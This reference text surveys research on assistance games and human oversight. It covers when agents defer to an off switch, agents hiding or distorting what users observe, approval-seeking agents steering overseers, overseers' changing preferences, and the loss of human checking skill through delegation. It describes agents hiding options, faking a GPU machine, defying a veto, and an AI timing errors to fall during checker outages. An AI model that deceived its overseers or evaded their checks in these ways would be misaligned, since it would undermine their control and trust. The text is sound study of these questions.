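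The change comes from the human's vetoes of type A code. When the human could not tell 1.0 from 1.1, a veto blocked both a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, so it helped on balance. Once they can tell the versions apart, they would veto type A code only on 1.0, where it is worth +1, so the agent avoids the veto by not asking. Always waiting would still have been worth 7/6, more than before the human's information improved, so not asking accounts for only 1/6 of a point of the increase.

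Giving the agent less information can also backfire by making it ask the human less often. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant can fix the bugs in a program. Its fixes always help a novice programmer, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks first when there are few or some. One that cannot tell some from many asks first only when there are few, because asking in the other cases would risk an expert refusing helpful fixes when there are many bugs.

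Letting the agent send more messages can likewise make it wait for the human more often or less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent can make three different observations, two of them rare. If it cannot send messages, it always waits. If it has two possible messages, it uses them to tell the human which rare observation it has made, and acts alone after the common one. When each rare observation has a probability of 1 per cent, the agent then waits only 2 per cent of the time. With a third message it can report every observation, and it can always wait again.

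These are existence proofs with carefully chosen payoffs, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also prove that better information or more messages never lower the expected payoff when both players play optimally. They still worry about the agent waiting less, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people want. Someone who relies on the off switch in case the payoff is wrong loses some protection each time the agent acts without asking, even if the payoff rises.

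The optimal pairs also require a sophisticated human. In the File Deletion Game, an agent that waits only when the code is modern reveals the code's type by waiting, and the human could use that information. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a human who infers nothing from being asked. The odd effects on deference remain, and giving this human better information can lower the payoff, which did not happen with the sophisticated human. An agent that controlled what such a person saw could have a reason to show them less.

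### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, examine that possibility in the larger assistance game. An action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first, or deleting parts of it, could produce the second.

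An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes if both players play optimally. In one example, an agent installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment. The optimal agent turns logging on so that the human sees any error message.

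Emmons and colleagues find three circumstances in which an agent that fully shares the human's goals may interfere anyway.

**The agent has information it cannot communicate directly.** A human asks for a list of available versions of a software package. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal, considered alone, destroys information. But a human who knows the policy learns more from the filtered list than from the full one, because every version left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that although some games require individual acts of interference, there is always an optimal pair of human and agent policies in which the agent's policy as a whole does not interfere.

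**The agent is trying to learn the human's preferences.** A user choosing between two computers on a shared cluster cares a lot about whether a machine is built around GPUs and only a little about its CPU brand. Both available machines are CPU-based, so if the agent displayed them accurately, the user's choice would reveal only the brand preference. The agent instead makes one look like a GPU machine, observes the user's choice, and uses what it learns to schedule later jobs.

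**The human makes mistakes.** A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If the user chooses with Boltzmann noise, the user with the summary always compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user sometimes compares 1 with 0, chooses wrongly more often in those cases, and gets about 3.86 on average, so the agent should show the summary.

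These incentives respond differently to a more sophisticated human and to better communication:

| Reason to interfere | Human plays optimally | Free, unlimited messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has facts the human lacks | Remains for single actions, but not for the policy as a whole | Disappears |
| Agent wants to learn preferences | Disappears | Disappears |
| Human makes random errors | Disappears, since an optimal human makes none | Can remain, since neither side need have anything private to say |

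Optimal play is difficult for the user in the cluster example, because they would have to use the choice between two ordinary machines as a code, picking the first to mean "I prefer graphics processors" whichever machine they wanted. Telling the agent directly is far more natural. But messages take time and people misread them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

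They also ran a simulation in which a human picks one of five products. The human sees one attribute of each product, the agent sees another attribute of some of them, and the agent can hide products from the human. When the agent had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more private information it had, the more products it did best to hide. When the simulated human chose almost at random, the agent did best to hide four of the five, even though it had less information than the human. Hiding four amounts to making the choice for the human, so an agent can take a decision away from its overseer without touching the off switch.

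Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. This choice is reasonable for the filtered list but harder to accept for the cluster, where an ordinary user who chose a graphics machine that did not exist would surely feel deceived.

### When a question works as a warning

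In the File Deletion Game, asking conveys information as a side effect. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes this effect central to its model. The interface comes from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which neither side has private information. The agent either plays (acts on its proposal) or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts or oversees. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In Tong's version, only the human knows how much each outcome matters to them, and only the agent knows how good its proposal is. "Contextual bandit" means that each round presents a fresh situation that earlier actions did not affect, although beliefs carry over.

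Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. If the rack is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator. If a bracket is broken, the stack will probably topple, and the retrieval is worth −840. The robot's sensors can detect the broken bracket, but the operator can't see it and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

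An operator who infers nothing from being asked values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. This is positive, so they trust the robot. They would oversee only if they thought the probability of a hazard was above 430/1270, or about 0.34. The robot can predict that asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so it doesn't ask. The stack then collapses, which the robot knew would happen and both sides wanted to avoid.

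Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. An operator who minds toppled stacks will stop the retrieval whenever the robot asks. The robot puts the probability that this operator minds at 0.5. Asking about a hazard therefore saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average and loses 100. Asking is worthwhile as long as the probability that the operator minds is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The frequency of hazards doesn't affect this threshold, because the operator learns from the question that a hazard is present.

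So whether asking is worthwhile depends on what the overseer takes a question to mean. If the robot asked about every retrieval, its questions would carry no information, and the operator would return to 0.30 and trust it. The previous section considered the time and attention that frequent questions take, but they also weaken the warning each question gives. An operator who ignores this signal is most likely to trust a robot whose proposals are usually safe, so a good record can make the robot's rare warnings useless.

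The operator can learn over several rounds. In the example, 90 per cent of hazardous retrievals end in a way that never happens with a sound rack, so one accident will usually be enough. Alternatively, the robot can ask even when it expects the operator to trust it this time, so that the operator will oversee it in later rounds. If next round's payoffs count for 90 per cent as much as this round's, Tong's condition implies that the robot prefers this policy to never asking when the probability that the operator minds is above about 0.13. Tong does not derive the best mixture of the two approaches, and the first hazardous retrieval still goes ahead under either one.

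### Informing and steering

When the robot's questions work as warnings, an operator who objects to toppled stacks stops every retrieval the robot asks about. The operator formally makes the decision, but the robot has already determined it by choosing to ask. This is harmless here because the robot has the same goal as the operator. A variant of the running example shows why that shared goal matters.

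Suppose an action is good (+10) with probability 0.4 and bad (−10) with probability 0.6, so an overseer with no further information stops it. The agent knows which it is. If the agent reports truthfully, the overseer approves only good actions and has an expected payoff of 4. If the agent instead wants only approval, it recommends every good action and two thirds of the bad ones. Half of the recommended actions are then good, so their expected value is zero, and an overseer who approves anything worth at least zero approves them all. The agent wins approval 80 per cent of the time, and the overseer's expected payoff falls to 0, even though the overseer knows the agent's policy, reasons correctly and has calibrated beliefs throughout.

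Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can learn from such an agent. In their model, the person tries to guess a string of zeros and ones that only the AI system can see, while the system wants as many guesses as possible to be "one". Even if the system chooses the signalling scheme that is best for the person among those that serve the system best, the person's expected score is at most one and a half times what they would get with no signal.

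A shared payoff excludes this kind of agent by assumption and removes any reason, within the model, to distinguish informing people from steering them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs. According to the report, researchers disagree about where the line falls in practice. False beliefs are not a reliable test for manipulation, since *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) counts deception as only one form of it. The user who gets the short summary believes nothing false, but may not know that the agent chose that summary to make a mistake less likely.

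Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. In their games, an agent gains from doing so only if disclosure raises the shared payoff. The corrigibility criterion against manipulating programmers applies even when the manipulation benefits them. A shared payoff cannot express that rule, because hiding a fact and stating it score the same whenever they lead to the same outcome.

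## Assistance games in which the human learns or drifts

The overseers in the models so far may make mistakes or lack a fact about the world, but they know their own preferences, and those preferences don't change. Real people often have to try something before they know whether they like it, and their tastes change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models a human whose preferences are fixed but who has to learn them by experience.

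### A person who is still finding out

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each of several options, called arms, pays out at random, and the player doesn't know the averages. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The agent sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, possibly a different one.
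3. The human sees which arm the agent pulled and what it paid. The agent never sees the payout.

Theta now determines the arms' average payouts, and neither player knows it at the start. The human learns about it directly, while the agent learns only from the human's suggestions. The team tries to minimise regret, the payout it loses on average by not always pulling the best arm.

An agent can easily help a human who already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other. The agent can pull whichever arm the human has suggested most, and its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. No such limit exists when the human is still learning, because even a player who sees every payout has regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

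Chan and colleagues prove that an agent can still help if the human suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm, which is a fairly weak condition. The agent pulls every arm from time to time, whatever the human suggests, so that the human gets enough experience of each. It does this less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has suggested most often. The average regret per round then falls to zero.

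### Mistaking a trial for a slip

An agent that assumes settled preferences can be badly wrong about a person who is still learning. In an example made for this reference, a person chooses between two software tools every day. Tool A is familiar and always worth 0.5. Tool B is new and worth 1 on 80 per cent of days and 0 on the rest, so its average of 0.8 is better. The person tries B on the first day, and it fails. They then choose whichever tool has the better average so far, so they use A for the next nine days.

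Suppose the agent believes that the person knows which tool they prefer and picks the other by mistake 10 per cent of the time. It then treats the one day with B as a mistake. If it started with even odds, it now puts the odds that the person prefers A at 9⁸ to 1, about 43 million to 1.

An agent that knows the person is learning draws a much weaker conclusion. It infers from the switch to A that B failed once, but learns nothing more from the next eight days with A, because the person gained no new experience of B. If the agent initially considered every success rate for B equally likely, it now expects B to work a third of the time and sees a one in four chance that B is better than A.

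By the agent's own estimate, making the person try B again loses 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17 per trial on average, so ten trials lose about 1.7. Even if those trials settled how good B is, the expected gain afterwards would be only about 0.04 a day. The trials are therefore worthwhile only if more than forty days remain after them.

Chan and colleagues prove a general version of the trap. If the human always suggests the arm that looks best so far, and the agent always pulls the arm suggested most often, then in some games the two may settle permanently on the worse arm. They also trained agents to help five kinds of simulated learner in a game with four arms and fifty rounds. The table shows how much the agent's help changed the total payout, depending on what the agent assumed during training.

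| Simulated human | Agent has the right model of learning | Agent assumes settled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might be good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
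| Near-optimal learner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An agent that assumed settled preferences did worse than no help for four of the five learners. When the agent used the right model, its small loss with the near-optimal learner came from imperfect training, since an agent can always copy the learner's suggestions.

The same trap can affect an overseer with a veto. In the running example, an overseer who can't tell good actions from bad ones in advance, and goes by the average outcome so far, will stop every later action if the first turns out badly. They then lose an average gain of 2 per round, and each veto prevents the experience that might have changed their mind. An agent that understands this has a reason to carry out a vetoed action to educate the overseer, which may be good assistance but defies the veto.

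### Good learners can be hard to help

A person who learns poorly alone can be a better partner for the agent than one who learns well. One example is a person who follows the "stay after a win, switch after a loss" strategy. Alone, they never settle on the best arm because they leave it after every loss, so their regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. But if rewards are either 1 or 0, the agent can infer the last reward exactly from the person's next suggestion, and so can play as well as if it had seen every reward itself. In the simulations, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Thompson sampling does well alone, but its random choices obscure what the person has seen, and the agent's help reduced its regret by only 0.60.

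Chan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much information the suggestions must carry about which arm is best. With sixteen arms, no agent can keep its error rate to 10 per cent or less unless the suggestions carry at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. The experiments used simple programs in place of humans, so the results show which features of a learner matter but not how strongly real people show them.

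Later work examines what an observer can infer from a learner's choices. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer who models the learner's exploration can estimate the true payouts, which is generally impossible from watching someone who already behaves optimally. How much the learner explores limits the accuracy of these estimates. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) instead aims to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arms, which may be false. Its method works only while the learner is still exploring, because many different beliefs could lead someone to pick the same arm nearly every time. An agent may therefore find an overseer with fixed habits easy to predict, yet learn little about how strongly the overseer holds their preferences.

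### Preferences that change between rounds

In the assistive bandit, theta is fixed while the human's knowledge of it changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead models a human who always knows theta, which can be different in every round. The assistant responds to the human's action, and the two share a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the agent in the bandit, this assistant sees the reward.

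They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

Regret = α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward the pair received in round t, the sums run over all T rounds, and the maximum is over pairs of policies, π_H for the human and π_A for the assistant. α is the share of the best total that the pair aims for. A fixed pair of policies can cope with changing preferences because the human's actions can serve as a code for what they currently want. For example, the human puts the kettle on when they want tea and takes out the grinder when they want coffee, and the assistant fetches whatever goes with it.

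Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a way to announce new policies through sequences of actions, the rate improves to √T. For example, if the best pair would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,060. The two rates then correspond to shortfalls of 1,000 and 100 from that target, multiplied by factors that grow with the number of available actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 0.63 unless two classes of computational problem that researchers believe to be different are the same.

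The human in this scheme changes policy rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each action the human might take, and updates only the one for the action it has just seen. The human's part is less plausible, because few people would recompute a joint plan from all their past preferences during an everyday task. The results are proofs about two algorithms, and the paper includes no experiments with people.

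The guarantees also depend on Nature fixing the whole sequence of preferences, θ₁ to θ_T, before the first round. The preferences can change arbitrarily from round toround, but the assistant cannot influence them, even if it would gain by doing so.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this assumption is necessary for low regret. In their counterexample, the assistant has to name the human's current preference, and the human has one signal fewer than there are preferences. With three preferences and two signals, a fixed code that covers the two most common preferences is right at least two thirds of the time. But if nature can choose each preference in response to earlier play, it can always choose one that the pair will get right at most half the time. The pair's regret is then at least a sixth of a point per round, however long the game lasts. This is a worst case, because nature chooses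 preferences to defeat the pair, and a person whose tastes respond to an assistant hardly does that. But it shows that the guarantees do not carry over to preferences that react to the play.

### People who adapt to the agent

Even when theta is fixed, people may adapt to an agent that learns from them, as the teachers in the cooking game did. People who do this are called pedagogic, and those who simply pursue the goal are called literal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study robots that expect either a pedagogic or a literal human.

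In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The square needs both new blocks at the side, and the tower needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal human who wants the square must place a block at the side, while one who wants the tower might place it at the side or on top. If the robot expects a literal human and starts with probability b that the goal is the square, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b).

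With b at 0.2, the result is one third. The robot still assigns the tower a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and ruins the square. The human can't prevent this, because a block the human placed on top would also lead to a tower. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation, which arises whenever b is below one third.

A robot reasons differently if it expects the human to be teaching it. Someone who wanted the tower could have put a block on top, which would have left no doubt and taken no extra effort. Since the human didn't, the robot concludes that they want the square. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever it believed before.

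But the human may not be teaching. The rates below, calculated for this reference, are the percentages of games that end in the right shape when b is 0.2 and people want the square 20% of the time.

| Robot's assumption | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Human is literal | 80 | 80 |
| Human is pedagogic | 60 | 100 |

A literal human who wants the tower places the first block at the side half the time, and a robot that expects teaching then builds a square. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove more generally, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does at least as badly as one that wrongly expects none, provided that teaching improves the result when the robot expects none.

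They also tested the assumption on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them and use what it learned to earn points. A robot had to infer from the moves which colours were safe. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the literal model, which assumes no teaching, fitted 30 per cent of the would-be teachers better.

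Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model is accurate. The block example supports them to some extent. A person who has learned the convention can always get the shape they want from this robot, while a person who wants the square can never get it from the other robot. But they computed the robot's beliefs without testing any people, and the convention helps only those who know it. For a shutdown command, a signal that means the same thing to a literal human and a pedagogic one would be safer.

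### Agents that plan around human learning

A pedagogic human changes the agent's beliefs, but the agent can also change the human's. Chan and colleagues let the agent choose in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained agent first pulled arms evenly to give the human experience, then watched what the human chose, and finally pulled the arm it had judged best. It planned around the human's learning, but only as a means to a higher payout.

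*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes human learning the goal. In its coaching game, theta is the learner's skill, from 0 to 1, and the coach's actions partly determine the probability of each next skill level. The learner wants to perform well now, with help if it is available. The coach's reward is how well the learner would do if all help stopped. This is no longer an assistance game, because the learner and coach have different payoffs.

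The coach was an AI system for drone racing in a simulator. It mixed the learner's steering commands with those of an expert program and varied the mix from moment to moment. Since real skill is hard to observe, Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners, who could gain skill from successes and failures, and rewarded the coach each time their skill increased. They then tested it in a study of 33 people, with 11 assigned to each of three coaches. Everyone flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes, and then flew two more alone.

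| Coach | Average reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Reduces help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Steps in only to prevent failure | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The improvement with the skill-building coach was statistically significant on both measures, but its advantage over the other two coaches was not significant, with p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, so the ranking of the coaches is still uncertain. The study does show that an agent can plan for a change in a person and that the person can then improve. However, the learners had signed up for this change and the researchers could check it with a stopwatch, neither of which is generally true of a change in preferences.

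### Finding a preference or making one

People form some preferences only when someone asks about them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a first-time buyer of hiking boots who can't say how much lug depth (tread depth) they want because they have never heard of it. In the paper's model, a user can state some preferences when asked, others only after seeing examples, and others only after an explanation.

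Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed an example or an explanation for at least one. People could state a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The researchers also had five language models recommend products to simulated users who needed the same kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but when it had to talk to the users, they ended up with the right item only 28 per cent of the time. The models asked many questions but hardly ever explained anything.

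An explanation of lug depth might help the buyer discover a preference already implicit in the hikes they planned, or it might create one, perhaps for the boots with the highest profit margin. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help users work out what they want, and they draw this distinction explicitly. Their simulated users can adopt only preferences they were already disposed towards, so the assistant can't create new ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have no initial direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want. Saracay and colleagues similarly avoid the problem by giving each simulated user a target item before the conversation starts.

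### Change to track and change to cause

In the online assistance game, the next theta may depend on the current one and on chance, but not on what the agent does, so the agent's task is to track it. In the coaching game, the next theta also depends on the agent's action, so the agent partly chooses it. The difference is whether theta would have been the same if the agent had acted differently, and a record of the person's choices can't show that. If someone's taste drifts towards jazz while a music service plays them jazz, the log looks the same whether the service followed the drift or caused it.

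Confusing the two also undermines the usual measure of success. Suppose an assistant's clumsy first week puts someone off cooking, so that the best any assistant could then earn falls from 0.8 per round to 0.2. If the assistant then earns 0.2 in every round, its assistance regret is close to zero, because the benchmark uses the preferences the person ended up with. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this flaw in ordinary regret, which compares the player with one who made different moves while the environment kept reacting to the original ones. They proposed policy regret, which compares what the player earned with what it would have earned if the environment had reacted to the other moves. The assistant's policy regret is 0.6 per round.

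Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret if the environment's response can depend on all past actions, since a single early move may do permanent damage. If the environment's memory is limited, the learner can repeat each action for longer than that memory lasts and observe the settled effect. This converts a √T guarantee on ordinary regret over T rounds into a T^(2/3) guarantee on policy regret. The method might suit an assistant whose effect on people wears off within days, but it wouldn't suit one that changes them permanently. Policy regret also assumes that a single scale can measure how well the person fares before and after the change.

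## An overseer whose competence depends on the agent

The drone-racing coach left people better at flying alone, but help from an AI system can also leave people less skilled. Someone who hands over a task loses the practice that taught them to judge how well it is done. The agent may therefore raise its overseer's error rate, e, and a model with a constant e cannot represent this.

### Skill and reliance as a feedback loop

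Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI system. Two quantities describe the person at any moment. Skill, h, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how well they do the task alone. Delegation, d, is the share of tasks they hand over. The AI's own skill, a, stays fixed. (The paper uses θ for skill, but θ already stands for the reward parameter here.) A task done by the person has a loss of (1 − h)², and a task done by the AI has a loss of (1 − a)². The two quantities change as follows:

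Rate of change of h = h(1 − h) · [(1 − d)(1 − h) − λdh]

Rate of change of d = κd(1 − d) · [(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − d)(1 − h) is learning, which comes only from the tasks the person still does and slows as they have less left to learn. The term λdh is forgetting, which grows with delegation, and λ sets its strength. In the second equation, the person delegates more when the AI's results are better than their own and less when the AI's results are worse, and κ sets how quickly the person adjusts. The factors h(1 − h) and d(1 − d) keep h and d between 0 and 1.

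If the person delegated a fixed share d of tasks, their skill would settle at (1 − d)/(1 − d + λd), wherever it started. With λ = 2 and d = 0.4, it would settle at about 0.43.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, one in which the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing, and another in which they have no skill and delegate everything. A person who outperforms the AI delegates less, gets more practice and pulls further ahead, while one who does worse delegates more and falls further behind.

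Between these outcomes lies a saddle point, a state in which neither quantity changes but which most small disturbances upset. Delegation stands still only if the person is exactly as good as the AI, so h must equal a. Learning and forgetting then balance if

d = (1 − a) / (1 − a + λa)

When the AI's skill is 0.5 and λ is 2, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. At that point, learning (2/3 × 1/2) and forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 1/2) both equal 1/3.

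Suppose someone with a skill of 0.5 delegates 40 per cent of their tasks. Learning is 0.3 and forgetting is 0.4, so their skill drops below the AI's. They delegate more as a result and eventually lose the skill altogether. If they had started by delegating 25 per cent, learning would have exceeded forgetting and they would have ended up fully skilled.

A curve through the saddle point separates the two regions. It never falls as skill rises, so a beginner can cross it with modest delegation, while an expert has to delegate heavily.

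A better AI moves the whole boundary down, because people stop delegating only when they outperform it. Take a person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 30 per cent of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the person does better alone, delegates less and becomes fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.7, the saddle point moves to a skill of 0.7 and a delegation of about 0.18. The same person now sees the AI do better, delegates more and loses the skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who delegates at all, there is some level of AI skill beyond which they end up in the low-skill region.

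The person may not notice anything wrong, since delegating to a better AI improves their results at first. They eventually do worse than they would have without it, but this conclusion relies on the strong assumption that a person who works alone always reaches perfect skill and so overtakes any AI. If AI systems stay ahead of every human at a task, delegation might never lower the quality of the work, but it would still leave nobody able to check it.

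Some changes to the model make the outcome less severe. If people also learn by studying the AI's work, their skill in the low-skill outcome rises above zero but stays below the AI's. A penalty on delegation has the same effect as making the AI less capable. Adding 0.16 to the loss on each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.7 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5, which is enough for the person in the example to avoid the low-skill outcome. Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly for tractability and did not fit them to data on people, so the two regions are more informative than the exact boundary between them.

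### A better checker can leave a weaker overseer

An overseer needs to recognise bad work, which is a different skill from producing good work. Gan and Gan (2026) model this skill in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, an organisation wants to catch a particular kind of error using trained staff and an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Staff lose their skill over time unless practice or training renews it, and both cost money. The organisation looks ahead, expects outages, and pays for all the harm that missed errors cause.

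The staff's evidence adds to the checker's, but with diminishing returns. When the checker already catches nearly everything, more human skill prevents few further errors, so the organisation invests less in it. Gan and Gan calculate the result for three checkers, each of which fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
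|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, staff detect barely more errors at the start of an outage than people with no specific training, who would detect 12.6 per cent. The gap between organisations mostly closes within ten periods because retraining starts immediately. The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages don't describe any real workplace.

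Over a long history that includes outages, the organisation misses fewer errors with the best checker than with the least informative one (8.8 per cent against 15.0 per cent). During the outages alone, it misses more (41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent). In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people lose their skill because they follow short-run results. Here the organisation isn't being careless. A planner with perfect foresight gives up the skill because, on average, it is no longer worth maintaining.

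The result does not always hold. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, so improving them could increase investment in skill. In the model, this can also happen when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms. The result also requires that human skill adds something while the checker is working. If staff mattered only during outages, improving the checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

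A plan to retrain people after a failure doesn't solve the problem, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above a required level of 1 until then, their skill must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

The organisation could instead commit to a minimum detection rate, such as half of all errors, whenever the checker is down. This does not raise its costs with the two weaker checkers, but raises them by about 15 per cent with the best one. It could also accept more false alarms during an outage. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, staff who work with the best checker detect 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent, without any extra skill. Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, reactor operators keep their active status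 only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter.

A minimum has a particular advantage if the errors come from an AI system that can choose when to make them. Such a system would wait for the start of an outage, when an organisation that minimises its average losses is weakest. The minimum holds at every moment, but only for the kinds of error the organisation thought to specify.

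### Whether lost skill comes back

Staff in this model recover within a few periods. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion, that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's, with added social pressure to delegate. In the same letters, skill changes at the rate

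α(h + r)(1 − h)(1 − d) − βhd

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The factor h + r expresses the idea that people need some skill to acquire more, and r is a small remaining ability to learn from nothing.

The claim of irreversibility depends on this factor. Park and colleagues set α to 0.05 and r to 0.01, so a person with no skill who stops delegating starts learning at a rate of only 0.0005. They state in their appendix that reaching a skill of one half would take about 2,000 units of time. This matches the time scale 1/(αr), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Learning is already about ten times faster at a skill of 0.1. Solving the equation gives about 92 units, and the paper's sensitivity analysis gives 78 for the same r and 28 when r is 0.25.

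Losing the skill is about as slow. If β is also 0.05, which is within the range the paper tests, a person who delegates everything takes 78 time units to fall from a skill of 0.5 to 0.01. These numbers don't imply that recovering from a decade of delegation would take centuries.

Replacing h + r with 1, so that beginners learn as readily as anyone else, cuts the recovery to 14 units. Both stable outcomes remain, because they arise from people delegating more when the AI outperforms them. So people can still get stuck in the low-skill state while they keep using the AI, but how hard it is to recover afterwards depends mainly on how beginners learn. A small r is perhaps more plausible for a profession whose last teachers have retired than for one person who can take a course.

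The paper also reports that human skill collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full human capability. This threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. In the underlying equations, the high-skill outcome stays stable until AI capability reaches 1, but random fluctuations in the simulations push people out of it earlier. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. In their simulations at an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill.

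### The colonoscopy evidence

The closest real-world test comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The researchers compared procedures performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

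Critics have raised several objections:

- The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed. Zhou suspects that some differences remain even after statistical adjustment. One known difference points the other way, however. The later group included more men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often, so detection should have risen.
- The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find.
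- With two three-month windows in one country, the season or a general trend could explain the fall, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in this study alone.
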